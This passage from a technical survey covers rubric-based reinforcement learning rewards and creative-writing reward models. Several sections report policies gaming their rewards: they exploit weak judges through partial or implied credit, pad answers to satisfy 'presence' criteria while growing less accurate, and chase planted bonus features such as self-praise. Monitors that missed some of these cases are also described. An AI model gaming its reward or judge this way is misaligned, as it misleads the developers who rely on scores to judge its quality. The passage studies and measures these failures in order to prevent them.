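$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\,g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}.$$

A criterion with a positive weight describes something desirable and adds its weight to the score when the response meets it. A criterion with a negative weight describes a fault and adds the size of its weight when the fault is absent. The reward always lies between 0 and 1. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) instead subtracts the weights of faults that are present and divides by the positive weights alone, so a bad response can score below zero. For any one prompt, each version of the reward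 is a straight-line function of the other, so GRPO's normalisation gives both the same advantages.

One of Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics is for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a patient whose blood is dangerously acidic. In the reference answer, the full deficit is 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the recommended initial dose is only about 150 mEq because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. Suppose response A is brief and recommends 150 mEq, while response B explains everything well but recommends 400 mEq.

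| Criterion (shortened) | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the correct formula | 5 | met | met |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 5 | met | not met |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 4 | met | met |
| Shows the steps of the calculation | 3 | not met | met |
| Uses the patient's data accurately | 3 | not met | met |
| Interprets the base deficit | 2 | not met | met |
| Fails to mention the risk of overcorrection | −1 | not met | not met |
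| **Reward** | | **15/23 = 0.65** | **18/23 = 0.78** |

Response B scores higher despite giving the wrong dose, because three lesser criteria together outweigh the one it failed. GRPO would give every token of B, including the wrong dose, a higher advantage than the tokens of A. For training, Gunjal and colleagues replaced the individual weights with one value per label (1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall). B still scores higher with those values, by 0.81 to 0.68.

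### What a rubric gains over a single grade

Gunjal and colleagues compared several rewards by training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In one experiment they trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

| Reward used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| One grade from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| One grade, with a reference answer for the judge | 31.7% |
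| Rubric from a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric from a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric from physicians | 34.8% |

The reference answer accounts for much of the improvement. A judge that saw the reference answer and gave one grade did almost as well as a judge with a rubric that a model had written without seeing that answer. In larger experiments with about 20,000 prompts each in medicine and science, the best rubric method beat the plain grade by up to a relative 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as "response is concise", did worse than criteria specific to each prompt.

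The best method showed the judge the rubric and asked for one overall grade instead of using the weighted sum, so the benefit seems to come mostly from telling the judge what to look for. The weights mattered little. Removing the importance labels raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, and removing the pitfalls left it at 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that models are poor at writing pitfalls because this requires anticipating how the policy will go wrong.

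Rubrics helped small judges most. This matters because a training run needs a judgement on every rollout, and small judges cost less to run. Rubrics can also complement automatic checks. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a study in which combining verifiable rewards for closed problems with rubric rewards for open questions worked better than using either alone.

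HealthBench is also scored with rubrics, so a policy could score high on it despite having become worse in ways that rubrics tend to omit. GPQA avoids this problem by using multiple-choice questions, but the gain on it was much smaller.

### Training against a weak judge and a strong one

In May 2026, Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI published the most detailed study of how this kind of training goes wrong. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 science prompts, using rubrics from a public collection generated by machine. In each field, they used GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge in one run and GPT-OSS-120B as a strong judge in another. A panel of three frontier models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, scored the same responses against the same criteria, but its scores were not used in training.

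Before training, they compared each judge's marks with the panel's majority vote.

| Judge and field | Agrees | Wrongly passes | Wrongly fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| Weak, science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Strong, medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| Strong, science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |

These figures are shares of all judgements, whereas the error rates $a$ and $b$ of the previous section are shares of the bad work and of the good work. Converting them to $a$ and $b$ requires the share of criteria that the panel passes. If that is about a third, the weak science judge passes about 30% of unmet criteria and fails about 13% of met ones. These rates sum to 0.43, well below 1, so constant errors of this size would only slow learning.

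In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel's reward rose from 0.25 to about 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450, while the weak judge's reward kept rising. This is worse than slow learning, and it suggests that the policy learned to cause errors in the weak judge's scoring.

To measure this, Mahmoud and colleagues define an exploitation rate. Every 25 steps, they collect the criteria that the training judge credits now but didn't credit at the previous check. The rate is the share of these, by weight, that all three panel models reject:

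$$E(t) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\,N_k(t)\,U_k(t)}{\sum_k w_k\,N_k(t)}.$$

The sum runs over all criteria of 300 test prompts. $N_k(t)$ is 1 if the judge newly credits criterion $k$ at check $t$, and $U_k(t)$ is 1 if the panel unanimously rejects it. If the judge newly credits ten criteria of equal weight and the whole panel rejects four of them, the rate is 40%. A single panel vote in favour clears a credit, so the rate is probably an underestimate.

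| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Larger policies had the same problem. With 14 and 32 billion parameters, the medical rate under the weak judge also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. The rate can rise because there are more false credits or fewer real ones, and once a policy stops improving, chance differences between checks make up more of the new credits. But chance differences can't explain why the panel's reward fell.

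Scores on HealthBench, which uses physicians' criteria and a different judge, also rose and then fell. The medical policy trained with the weak judge rose from 21.4% to 29.3% at step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 31.9% at step 350 and finished at 31.6%.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 false credits into three kinds of judge failure. In 36.0% of cases, the judge accepted a response that met only some parts of the criterion. In 34.6%, the judge credited content that the response implied but never stated. In the other 29.4%, it accepted a related idea, or just the right topic, in place of the specific claim. The strong judge made about one-seventh as many errors, in nearly the same proportions. Putting only one requirement in each criterion would probably prevent many errors of the first kind.

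The panel also makes mistakes. On a separate set of criteria that human experts had marked, the panel's models scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives passes and fails equal weight. The strong judge scored about 80 and the weak judge about 75. Since the strong judge did about as well as the panel's models, some of its apparent errors may be the panel's.

A panel is also too expensive for many developers to consult throughout training. As a cheaper warning sign, Mahmoud and colleagues propose the self-internalization gap, which needs only the policy's own probabilities. They put the rubric in the policy's instructions and sample ten responses $o$ to each test prompt. Then they compare how probable the policy finds those responses without the rubric and with it:

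$$\Delta = \mathrm{mean}\big[\ell^{\text{prompt}}(o) - \ell^{\text{rubric}}(o)\big],$$

where $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. The gap is normally negative. It moves towards zero as the policy, given only the prompt, comes to write as it would with the rubric in view.

Across the four main runs, the gap had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's reward, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The training judge's reward peaked at or near the end of every run, so it gave no sign that training should stop earlier.

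With the rubric in its instructions, the untrained medical model already scored 0.75 with the panel. Without the rubric, training against the weak judge never raised its score above 0.38. The model could evidently write most of what the criteria required but lacked information about which content would earn credit. Training on rubrics may therefore consist largely of learning to anticipate them, which is only as useful as the rubrics are good. The self-internalization gap can't detect a bad rubric, because it measures only how fully the policy has absorbed the rubric's contents.

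### Faults that the rubric leaves out

Mahmoud and colleagues also found that a better judge doesn't solve the problem. They had the panel compare answers from the final medical policy of the strong-judge run with the original model's answers on 500 prompts. The panel models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged without it.

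| Quality, rated from 1 to 7 without the rubric | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely reason is that the rubrics mainly rewarded answers for what they included. Criteria that require something to be present, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, carried 90.2% of the weight, while those for avoiding errors and other undesirable content carried only 8.6%. It is much easier to list the facts an answer should contain than all the ways it could mislead. During training, the share of "presence" criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of criteria it met for avoiding faults fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers grew from about 2,100 characters to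 5,800 and contained more false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues present this as a correlation because they didn't test whether training with a more balanced rubric would prevent the decline.

The judges without the rubric weren't neutral either. They had instructions to count false claims and to rank a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. More neutral instructions might have produced a smaller majority for the original model. The effect was also weaker on HealthBench prompts, where the overall rating fell only from 4.64 to 4.41. Still, the overall rating fell less under the strong judge than under the weak one. Mahmoud and colleagues found drops of 0.95 and 2.26 points respectively in medicine, and 0.31 and 1.65 in science.

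Research agents probably face the same problem. A rubric for a literature review can list the papers the review should discuss, but it can hardly list every way to misread them.

### Changing the criteria during training

If developers can't list the faults in advance, they can add criteria to the rubric as faults appear. Shao and colleagues did this for DR Tulu, a research agent with 8 billion parameters. Before training, a language model searches the web for material on each question and writes initial criteria from what it finds. At every training step, the same model reads the group's rollouts and adds new criteria. Positive criteria reward useful findings that the rubric lacked, and negative ones penalise bad behaviour, such as copying source passages word for word to make citations look precise. To limit computation, Shao and colleagues discard criteria on which all rollouts score the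 same and keep those with the widest spread of scores.

Reinforcement learning raised DR Tulu's average on four research benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6, but the evolving criteria account for only a small part of the gain. Training without them lowered scores by at most 2 points, although the difference grew during training. The initial search also helped. In a shorter experiment that started from an average of 54.7, the average rose to 54.8 with one general rubric, 55.6 with criteria written without a search, and 56.7 with criteria written after a search. All four benchmarks use rubrics, so these results provide little evidence about faults that rubrics omit.

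*RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubric before training starts. This repair could be combined with later changes, which would still be needed to address habits the policy develops during training.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, keep each prompt's criteria unchanged but ignore a random 30% or 50% of them at each training step. They score all rollouts of a prompt on the same subset, since otherwise the scores wouldn't be comparable.

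Let $\delta_k$ be a response's mark on criterion $k$ minus the group's average mark. The response's lead over the group is then proportional to $u = \sum_k w_k \delta_k$. If each criterion drops out independently with probability $f$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[u] = (1-f)\sum_k w_k\delta_k, \qquad \mathrm{Var}[u] = f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\delta_k^2.$$

The average lead shrinks by the same factor for every response, which GRPO's normalisation cancels, but the variance depends on how the lead is spread across criteria. Suppose one response leads by 4 points on a single criterion and another leads by 1 point on each of four criteria. With $f = 0.5$, both leads average 2, but the standard deviation is 2 for the first and 1 for the second. The training signal is therefore noisier for a trick that satisfies one criterion than for broad improvement. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition and don't claim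 to have shown that it is the mechanism.

They trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much per token, to measure quality on other benchmarks. The table gives the stronger judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter policy. The last three columns are averages over steps 400 to 600.

| Test | Peak without dropout | No dropout | 30% dropout | 50% dropout |
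|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| ResearchQA (science) | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |

Across all model sizes, the largest gains from dropout were 3 points in medicine and 7 in science. Dropout slows the decline but doesn't stop it. On the science test, stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have produced a policy 10 points better than the later average with 50% dropout, so dropout is most useful when the developer can't tell where the peak is. Too much dropout lowers the score. In medicine, a rate of 60% gave a score half a point below training without dropout.

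Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method, because 50% dropout removes both criteria in a pair only a quarter of the time. Yang and colleagues got better results at every model size by grouping similar criteria and keeping or dropping each group as a whole.

They also tested a method that gives more weight to criteria on which the rollouts differ most. It scored 27.0 on HealthBench-Hard, compared with 28.2 for ordinary training. This seems to conflict with Shao and colleagues' practice of keeping the criteria with the widest spread. One possible explanation is that DR Tulu's rubric keeps gaining new criteria, so the policy has less time to exploit any one of them, but neither group tested this.

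### Criteria that other points can't offset

In the bicarbonate example, good explanations made up for a wrong dose. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) prevents this with a method called RLR³, which gives zero to any response that fails an essential criterion. Response B would get 0, while response A would keep its 0.65. RLR³ also limits the judge to criteria that a program can't check. For the others, a language model extracts the relevant value from the response without seeing the correct one, and a program compares the two.

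Yu and colleagues tested RLR³ on questions about images, using three training sets and 15 benchmarks. With each training set, the average score was higher with RLR³ than with a reward for the final answer alone (77.7 vs. 76.4, 78.1 vs. 76.4 and 78.2 vs. 77.4). The comparison didn't include an ordinary rubric reward, so it doesn't show how much the zero rule or the program checks contributed.

A separate audit did isolate the effect of the program checks. On responses designed to deceive it, the judge wrongly passed 21.2% of criteria without the checks and 18.0% with them. On responses that never gave a final answer, it wrongly passed 15.1% without them and 11.5% with them. Accuracy on ordinary responses was about 95% either way, so a developer who tested the judge only on those would have missed the difference.

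*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests the weighted sum more directly. After medical training with a summed rubric, a model's answers covered more criteria but were less appropriate than before training, as judged by physicians' criteria that weren't used in training. Giving credit for a group of criteria only when the answer met all of them, without changing their wording, recovered a third of the loss. Shortening the answers recovered almost none of it, so excess length is probably more a symptom than the cause.

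With strict rules, GRPO gets no signal from a hard prompt if every rollout fails an essential criterion, because they all get zero even if some came much closer than others. The program checks suit some agents better than others. A program can confirm that a personal assistant booked the right date, but it can check very little of what makes a story good.

### Writing criteria from the differences between two responses

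Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, have the judge write the criteria after seeing the work. Their system, OpenRS, gives the judge two responses and a set of general principles. The judge lists the important differences, writes weighted criteria about them, and gives each criterion a verdict $v_k$ from −2 (the first response is much worse) to 2 (much better). The score of response $i$ against response $j$ is

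$$s_{ij} = \frac{\sum_k w_k v_k}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

Comparing every pair in a group of 16 responses would take 120 comparisons. Jia and colleagues choose one at random as a reference and compare the other 15 with it. They add separate points for requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit.

This approach can catch some faults that a fixed rubric omits. If one report buries its findings in background and the other doesn't, the judge can write a criterion about padding that nobody thought of beforehand. But a fault that both reports share won't show up as a difference between them, so if the policy drifts towards padding all its reports, the comparisons may stop penalising it.

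Listing the differences first made the judge more accurate. OpenRS was right on 90.7% of the comparisons in RewardBench v2, and on 88.9% without that step. When the judge wrote its criteria from the prompt alone, it was right on 86.2%.

Jia and colleagues then trained a policy with three different rewards and kept everything else the same. The average over five public tests was 68.4 with a conventional reward model, 69.4 when OpenRS scored each response separately, and 71.3 when it compared responses. One test, JudgeMark-v2, accounts for 2.1 of the 2.9 points that comparing responses gained over the reward model, so the improvement is less general than it looks. On EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding, the score fell by a point.

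### Detecting reward hacking from the rollouts

These remedies reduce reward hacking but don't end it, so developers still have to notice when it begins. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test environment called CHERRL. It adds a bonus to an ordinary rubric score whenever a response has a chosen feature, such as certain words, a blessing, self-praise or a fixed format. The researchers track the bonus separately, so they can see when the policy starts to pursue it at the expense of the task.

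They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with each of the four features on two datasets, and reward hacking appeared in six of the eight runs. It began between steps 68 and 478, generally sooner when the feature tended to accompany good answers early in training. On HealthBench, blessings were about equally common in good and bad answers, and the policy started exploiting them at step 68. Self-praise was more common in bad answers, and the policy didn't start exploiting it until step 460. Even so, the self-praising policy scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without the bonus.

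Wang and colleagues then built a language-model agent to find the starting point from the training records. The agent receives the prompts, responses, rubrics and total scores, but not the bonus. It compares early and late responses, forms a hypothesis about the shortcut, and searches for the step at which the shortcut began. Over the six runs, its estimates were off by 20 steps on average. Monitors that examined the policy's reasoning one step at a time missed three of the six cases.

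Detection is likely to be harder in practice, because each run contained only one artificial bias and a real judge has several that overlap. The agent also doesn't repair the reward. But a developer warned in time can go back to an earlier version of the policy. In Yang and colleagues' science run, going back to the peak would have helped more than dropout.

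## Scoring creative writing, where readers disagree

Two people who disagree about a ghost story may both have read it carefully, so a better judge couldn't settle the matter. To separate taste from error, write reader $i$'s rating of story $j$ as

$$y_{ij} = \mu_j + t_{ij} + e_{ij},$$

where $\mu_j$ is the average opinion of all readers, $t_{ij}$ is this reader's lasting departure from it, and $e_{ij}$ is noise, such as the effect of a hasty reading. If taste and noise have standard deviations $\sigma_t$ and $\sigma_e$, the average of $n$ readers' ratings has a variance of $(\sigma_t^2+\sigma_e^2)/n$ around $\mu_j$. With $\sigma_t = 2$ and $\sigma_e = 1$ on a ten-point scale, a thousand raters fix the average to within about 0.07 points. A typical reader still differs from that average by about 2 points, and more raters can't change this.

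### From choices to a single score

People use rating scales differently, so developers usually ask which of two stories a reader prefers. The Bradley–Terry model, which is the earlier formula $\sigma(r_i - r_j)$ for reward models, turns such choices into one score $r$ per story. Training minimises

$$-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}),$$

which pushes the two scores apart in the direction of the reader's choice. If a share $p$ of readers prefer $i$ to $j$, the best-fitting difference in scores is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. A 60% share gives a difference of 0.41, and an even split gives zero.

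Under the model, all readers share the same underlying scores, and their choices differ only by chance. Suppose instead that half the readers love bleak, experimental fiction and the other half warm comedy. Story A is strong and bleak, story B is strong and funny, and story C is competent and bland.

| Choice | Bleak-fiction readers | Comedy readers | All readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 86% | 14% | 50% |
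| C over A | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| C over B | 80% | 40% | 60% |

The Bradley–Terry scores for all readers together are 0 for A, 0 for B and 0.41 for C. Drafts like A and B therefore give GRPO no signal, as in the earlier example of evenly split readers. If one draft is like C, GRPO gives it an advantage of +1.41 and gives A and B −0.71 each. The policy learns to write stories like C, which neither group likes best, because readers in the example dislike the wrong story more than they like the right one. If the like and dislike were equally strong, all three stories would tie.

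The pooled score also doesn't show why readers disagree. A 60% share can mean that every reader slightly prefers C, or that 60% of readers always choose it and 40% never do. More comparisons by new readers would give the same 60% in both cases. Asking the same readers to repeat the comparison would distinguish the two, but preference datasets rarely include repeat judgments.

Real readers seem to differ in systematic ways. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, combined five datasets totalling 1,471 stories and 101 annotators. They measured 17 features of each text, such as sentence length and changes in sentiment, and trained a separate model to predict each reader's preferences. The readers fell into two clusters. One, mostly lay readers, gave more weight to readability and rich vocabulary, while the other, mostly experts, gave more to the development of themes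 and to emotional movement. This could explain why some studies find that readers prefer AI stories and others find the opposite. But each dataset used mainly one type of reader, so differences between the datasets' stories may account for some of the apparent difference in taste.

### Predicting readers' choices

There is also evidence that readers' tastes overlap enough to predict. For *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) paired Reddit stories written in response to the same prompt and compared their votes. They made 43,827 training pairs and 2,480 test pairs, keeping a pair only if the more popular story had appeared later, so that its lead didn't come from having more time to collect votes. In 65% of the remaining pairs the more popular story was longer, so they removed pairs until length stopped predicting the winner.

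An 8-billion-parameter Bradley–Terry model trained on these pairs chose the more popular story 78% of the time. The best general-purpose judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 73%, and small open models scored 56% to 60%. Newer judges may do better. The filtering mattered a great deal, since a small model trained on about a million pairs without the length filter reached only 70% and strongly preferred longer stories.

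The reward model did less well on new stories by GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. For each of 40 prompts, Fein and colleagues showed people the stories that the reward model ranked best and worst. The 46 participants chose the top-ranked story 57% of the time and the bottom-ranked story 41%. That is a small margin for stories from opposite ends of a ranking, but some of the shortfall may be because readers' tastes differ. If readers split 60–40 on a pair, a perfect predictor of the majority matches only 60% of individual choices.

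*StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder test, in which a model must pick the one preferred story out of four for each of 1,133 prompts. Guessing would score 25%. GPT-4o was the best existing model at 66.3%, and some specialised reward models scored below chance. Existing models did notably worse when a human wrote the preferred story and AI wrote the others. StoryReward, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 100,000 pairs, reached 75.0%.

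It is less clear whose taste that figure measures. For most test items, four language models voted on the ranking and people then checked it. People ranked the stories themselves only when the models disagreed strongly. About 6,000 of the training pairs reflect real readership figures, but a language model labelled more than half of all the training pairs. A separate test gives better evidence because human annotators did the ranking, ordering 16 stories for each of about 100 prompts. Xia and colleagues then had several reward models choose a favourite from each set. StoryReward's choice ranked below a rival's choice in fewer than 30% of cases.

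### Training a policy on predicted taste

Judges who had no part in training provide the most useful evidence of how reliable a reward remains once a policy starts optimising it. Accuracy on existing stories doesn't show this.

Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Creativity*, trained a judge to write a critique before choosing between two continuations of a story. Professional screenwriters had compared more than 4,000 pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro critiqued these pairs, and the researchers kept about 1,400 on which its verdict matched the screenwriter's regardless of which continuation came first. They trained the judge to imitate those critiques, then trained it with GRPO on the remaining pairs and on others where several language models agreed. The reward was +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. On 500 new pairs, the judge agreed with screenwriters 68.3% of the time, compared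 with 54.1% for a Bradley–Terry model of the same size.

In LitBench, by contrast, Fein and colleagues found that reasoning before the verdict lowered accuracy from 78% to 72%. They had ten times as many human comparisons, which may favour the simpler model, and Reddit voters may reward different qualities from screenwriters. Neither research team tested these explanations.

Li and colleagues used their judge to train a 72-billion-parameter policy, and human annotators compared its stories with those of other models on 300 new prompts. The annotators preferred its story to Gemini 2.5 Pro's in 59.1% of comparisons, preferred Gemini's in 25.4%, and called the rest ties. The critique-trained policy also won 62.7% of comparisons against a policy trained the same way but with a Bradley–Terry model as the judge. Because people judged the results, the gains are unlikely to come from tricks that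 work only on the training judge. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the judge still reflects the tastes of the annotators who supplied its labels.

#### Comparing drafts with each other

OpenRS, described in the previous section, compares each draft with a reference draft chosen at random from the same group. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea earlier to creative writing, mostly in Chinese. Its judge writes principles and a critique, then scores both drafts. A draft that beats the reference gets an advantage of +1 and any other gets −1, with no further normalisation. If nearly all drafts win or nearly all lose, the method discards the group, since the reference was probably an outlier.

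The judge was right on 57.5% of creative-writing comparisons, while a conventional reward model trained on far more data was right on 64.7%. Even so, the pairwise method, which used the judge, raised a 32-billion-parameter base model's score on a private writing test from 1.23 to 3.84, while the conventional reward raised it only to 2.83. The policy trained with the conventional reward sometimes wrote gibberish, but it scored higher on WritingBench, a public test scored by a language model (8.87, compared with 8.29). As with the checkers in Egashira and colleagues' experiments, the accuracy of the judge and the reward model before training was a poor guide to what the policy would learn to exploit.

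Jia and colleagues scored the private test with another reward model, which they had trained on human preferences for that purpose. Human annotators directly compared a different pair of policies, both trained on example texts before reinforcement learning. On 166 prompts, they preferred the pairwise policy 28 times and the conventional one 18 times, and rated them equal 120 times. Chance could easily produce that difference. The pairwise reward may therefore matter most when the policy starts out weak.

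#### Keeping taste apart from instructions

Some requirements of creative work are checkable. If a user asks for a slogan of at most 15 words, a beautiful slogan of 20 words has failed. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RLMR*, use a Bradley–Terry model trained on 200,000 labelled samples for quality and a language model to check constraints. They subtract a penalty $\delta$ from every draft that breaks a constraint, and make it large enough to put all such drafts below the group's average:

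$$\delta \ge \frac{n\,r^{\text{vio}}_{\max} + n\gamma - \sum_i r_i}{n-k}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of drafts, $k$ is the number that break a constraint, $r^{\text{vio}}_{\max}$ is the highest score among those, and $\gamma$ is how far below the average those drafts must score. Suppose three drafts score 8, 7 and 4, and the one that scored 8 is too long. With $\gamma = 1$, the penalty is $(24+3-19)/2 = 4$. The scores become 4, 7 and 4, and only the draft that scored 7 gets a positive advantage.

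The table gives results for a 32-billion-parameter model. Claude Sonnet 4 scored the model's responses on WritingBench, and the other two tests measure how well a model follows instructions.

| Reward | WritingBench | ComplexBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.14 | 74.8% | 83.4% |
| Quality only | 7.05 | 68.4% | 80.4% |
| Constraints only | 5.73 | 83.9% | 82.8% |
| Fixed average of both | 7.13 | 73.9% | 84.0% |
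| RLMR | 7.93 | 79.0% | 86.7% |

RLMR also filters out groups of drafts that carry little information. Without that filter it scored 7.34 on WritingBench, so the penalty may account for only a small part of its lead over the fixed average. When people compared outputs on 200 prompts, RLMR won 45.5% of comparisons with the quality-only policy and 33.5% of those with the fixed average, and the rest were ties or losses. The abstract reports a 72.75% win rate, which matches neither figure.

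#### Adding human examples to the reward

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, combine a judge with a discriminator, which is a model that learns to tell human stories from the policy's. Their method, VARL, multiplies the two rewards:

$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{story passes}] \times D.$$

The first factor is 1 if the judge prefers the policy's story to a human one and 0 otherwise. $D$ is the discriminator's estimated probability that a human wrote the story. The discriminator's input is only a short description of plot, style and tone, because a discriminator that read the full text relied heavily on length and made training unstable.

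Damani and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the judge. For the main evaluation, they used a stronger model, GPT-5.5, with a different prompt. The trained model's win rate against human-written stories rose from 2% to 22%. Training on the judge alone gave a slightly higher win rate but much less varied stories. No human readers evaluated the stories, so any preferences the two judges share would have gone unnoticed.

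*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) uses human examples to write the scoring criteria. One model searches for a rubric that makes the score gap between expert prose and the policy's prose as wide as possible. The policy then trains on that rubric, and the cycle repeats until that model can no longer find a gap. The tasks include continuing stories of Pulitzer and Nobel standard. The method produced large gains over the starting model, but the rubrics may be biased towards the starting model because they were derived partly from its output.

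### Length, stock phrasing and sameness

Optimising for a taste score changes prose in ways that readers didn't ask for. In Liao and colleagues' experiments, responses grew to more than 1,400 tokens on average when quality was the only reward. In Jia and colleagues' base-model comparison, the model trained on the conventional reward wrote responses 45% longer than those of the model trained on pairwise comparisons. Its responses also ended with more self-praise. Explanations of how well the text met the request made up 22% of their length, compared with 4% for the pairwise model. Uniform credit encourages such additions because their tokens receive the same advantage as the story's.

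Stock phrasing is harder to measure. One attempt, the Creativity Index, measures how much of a text could be assembled from snippets already on the web. Marco and colleagues cite findings that training on human preferences lowers a model's index by about 30%, and that professional authors score 66% higher than language models. *POLARIS* (2026), a method for training small models to write long stories, includes predictability and cliché in the judge's rubric. This rewards the policy for avoiding familiar plots, but the policy may also learn a new formula that the judge doesn't detect, as in the rubric exploitation described earlier.

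A judge that scores one story at a time can miss a loss of variety across stories, even if it scores each one perfectly, because any one of the similar stories may be good. Damani and colleagues found that more than half the stories from a policy trained only on the judge's verdicts had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories. About 30% of the policy's stories were overwritten, compared with almost none from the other methods.

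A discriminator can respond to an overused feature because it learns how often each feature occurs. If a feature appears in a share $h$ of human stories and $m$ of the policy's, the ideal discriminator gives a story with that feature the score $h/(h+m)$. Suppose 10% of human stories and 50% of the policy's are ominous. Judged by tone alone, an ominous story scores $0.1/(0.1+0.5) = 0.17$, while a story with any other tone scores $0.9/(0.9+0.5) = 0.64$. The advantage of writing another ominous story therefore shrinks as the policy writes more of them. The same formula gives almost no score to a feature that human examples never contain, so it may discourage real novelty as well as cliché.

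### Credit for a scene or a sentence

All these rewards give one score to the whole text, which is hard to divide because the parts of a story depend on each other. Suppose a mystery with a clue in the opening scene and a twist at the end scores 8, but would score 4 with only one of them and 5 with neither. Removing either from the finished story lowers the score by 4, so each seems to deserve 4 points, yet together they add only 3 to the version with neither. A judge that scored the story as it grew would penalise the clue for lowering the score from 5 to 4, then give the twist all the credit for raising it from 4 to 8. The next section covers general ways to divide such a score.

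Several researchers have tried scoring units smaller than a whole story. *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (2026) treats each chapter as a separate rollout. The policy writes the chapter and updates a record of facts about the story, and three judges with different rubrics score the result. GRPO compares eight attempts from the same starting point. After 48 training steps, the judges rated the chapters higher, and the density of contradictions was about a fifth lower. Chapter-level rewards work well for catching contradictions because a judge can check a chapter against the earlier ones. They work less well for an opening clue, whose value depends on a chapter that hasn't been written yet.

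*R2-Write* (2026) rewards revision. A language model finds the passages in the policy's reasoning where the policy recognises a problem and proposes a solution, and the process reward is the average score of those passages. The policy receives this reward only if its final answer also scores above zero, so it can't be rewarded for thoughtful-looking revisions when the answer is bad. But averaging gives useful and pointless corrections the same credit, so the method rewards revising well in general rather than any particular revision.

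A critic that can locate a story's main weakness might provide finer-grained credit. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*, Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth (2026) trained models to write feedback that addresses the most serious problem, fits the particular story and suggests a useful change. They trained separate reward models for these qualities on 1,920 pieces of human-rated feedback. The reward models' predictions correlated with human ratings at 0.87 for how specific the feedback was, but only 0.54 for whether it addressed the biggest problem, which matters most for credit assignment. They trained a critic but not a writer, so whether such feedback would improve a policy is an open question.

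Some of the stories in their data contain deliberate damage, such as a missing sentence or two sentences in the wrong order, so the location of the fault is known. Xia and colleagues similarly made about 30,000 training pairs by having a model rewrite human stories under instructions that limited the changes, for example to the ending. If a reward model scores two versions that differ only in their endings, the difference in score is due to the ending, given everything before it. Developers could use such pairs to test a method of passage-level credit before training a policy with it.

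### One reward for all readers, or several

One argument for a single reward is that readers share some tastes. Fein and colleagues point out that creative-writing courses assign many of the same books, and that expert writers often agree when they rank poetry and prose. A published story also has to serve readers the author will never meet. Pooled data are plentiful, while most individuals have rated only a few stories. If readers were split into ten equal groups, each group's reward model would have a tenth of the comparisons to learn from.

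However, a pooled reward can favour a story that is nobody's first choice, as in the earlier example. If the reward uses only the bleak-fiction readers' choices, the advantages become +0.95 for A, +0.43 for C and −1.38 for B. This signal is clear, but a comedy reader's reward would rank B above A. The policy then needs the intended audience as an input, or it will receive contradictory rewards for the same prompt.

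*StoryLens* (Cui, Mei and colleagues, 2026) supplies that information as a profile of each reader's tastes in plot, characters, language, setting and theme, based on reviews by 780 Goodreads members. Its reward model uses the Bradley–Terry loss but takes the profile as an extra input, so the same passage can score high for one reader and low for another. Cui, Mei and colleagues then used the reward model to train a policy that rewrites passages from novels, with a penalty for large changes in length.

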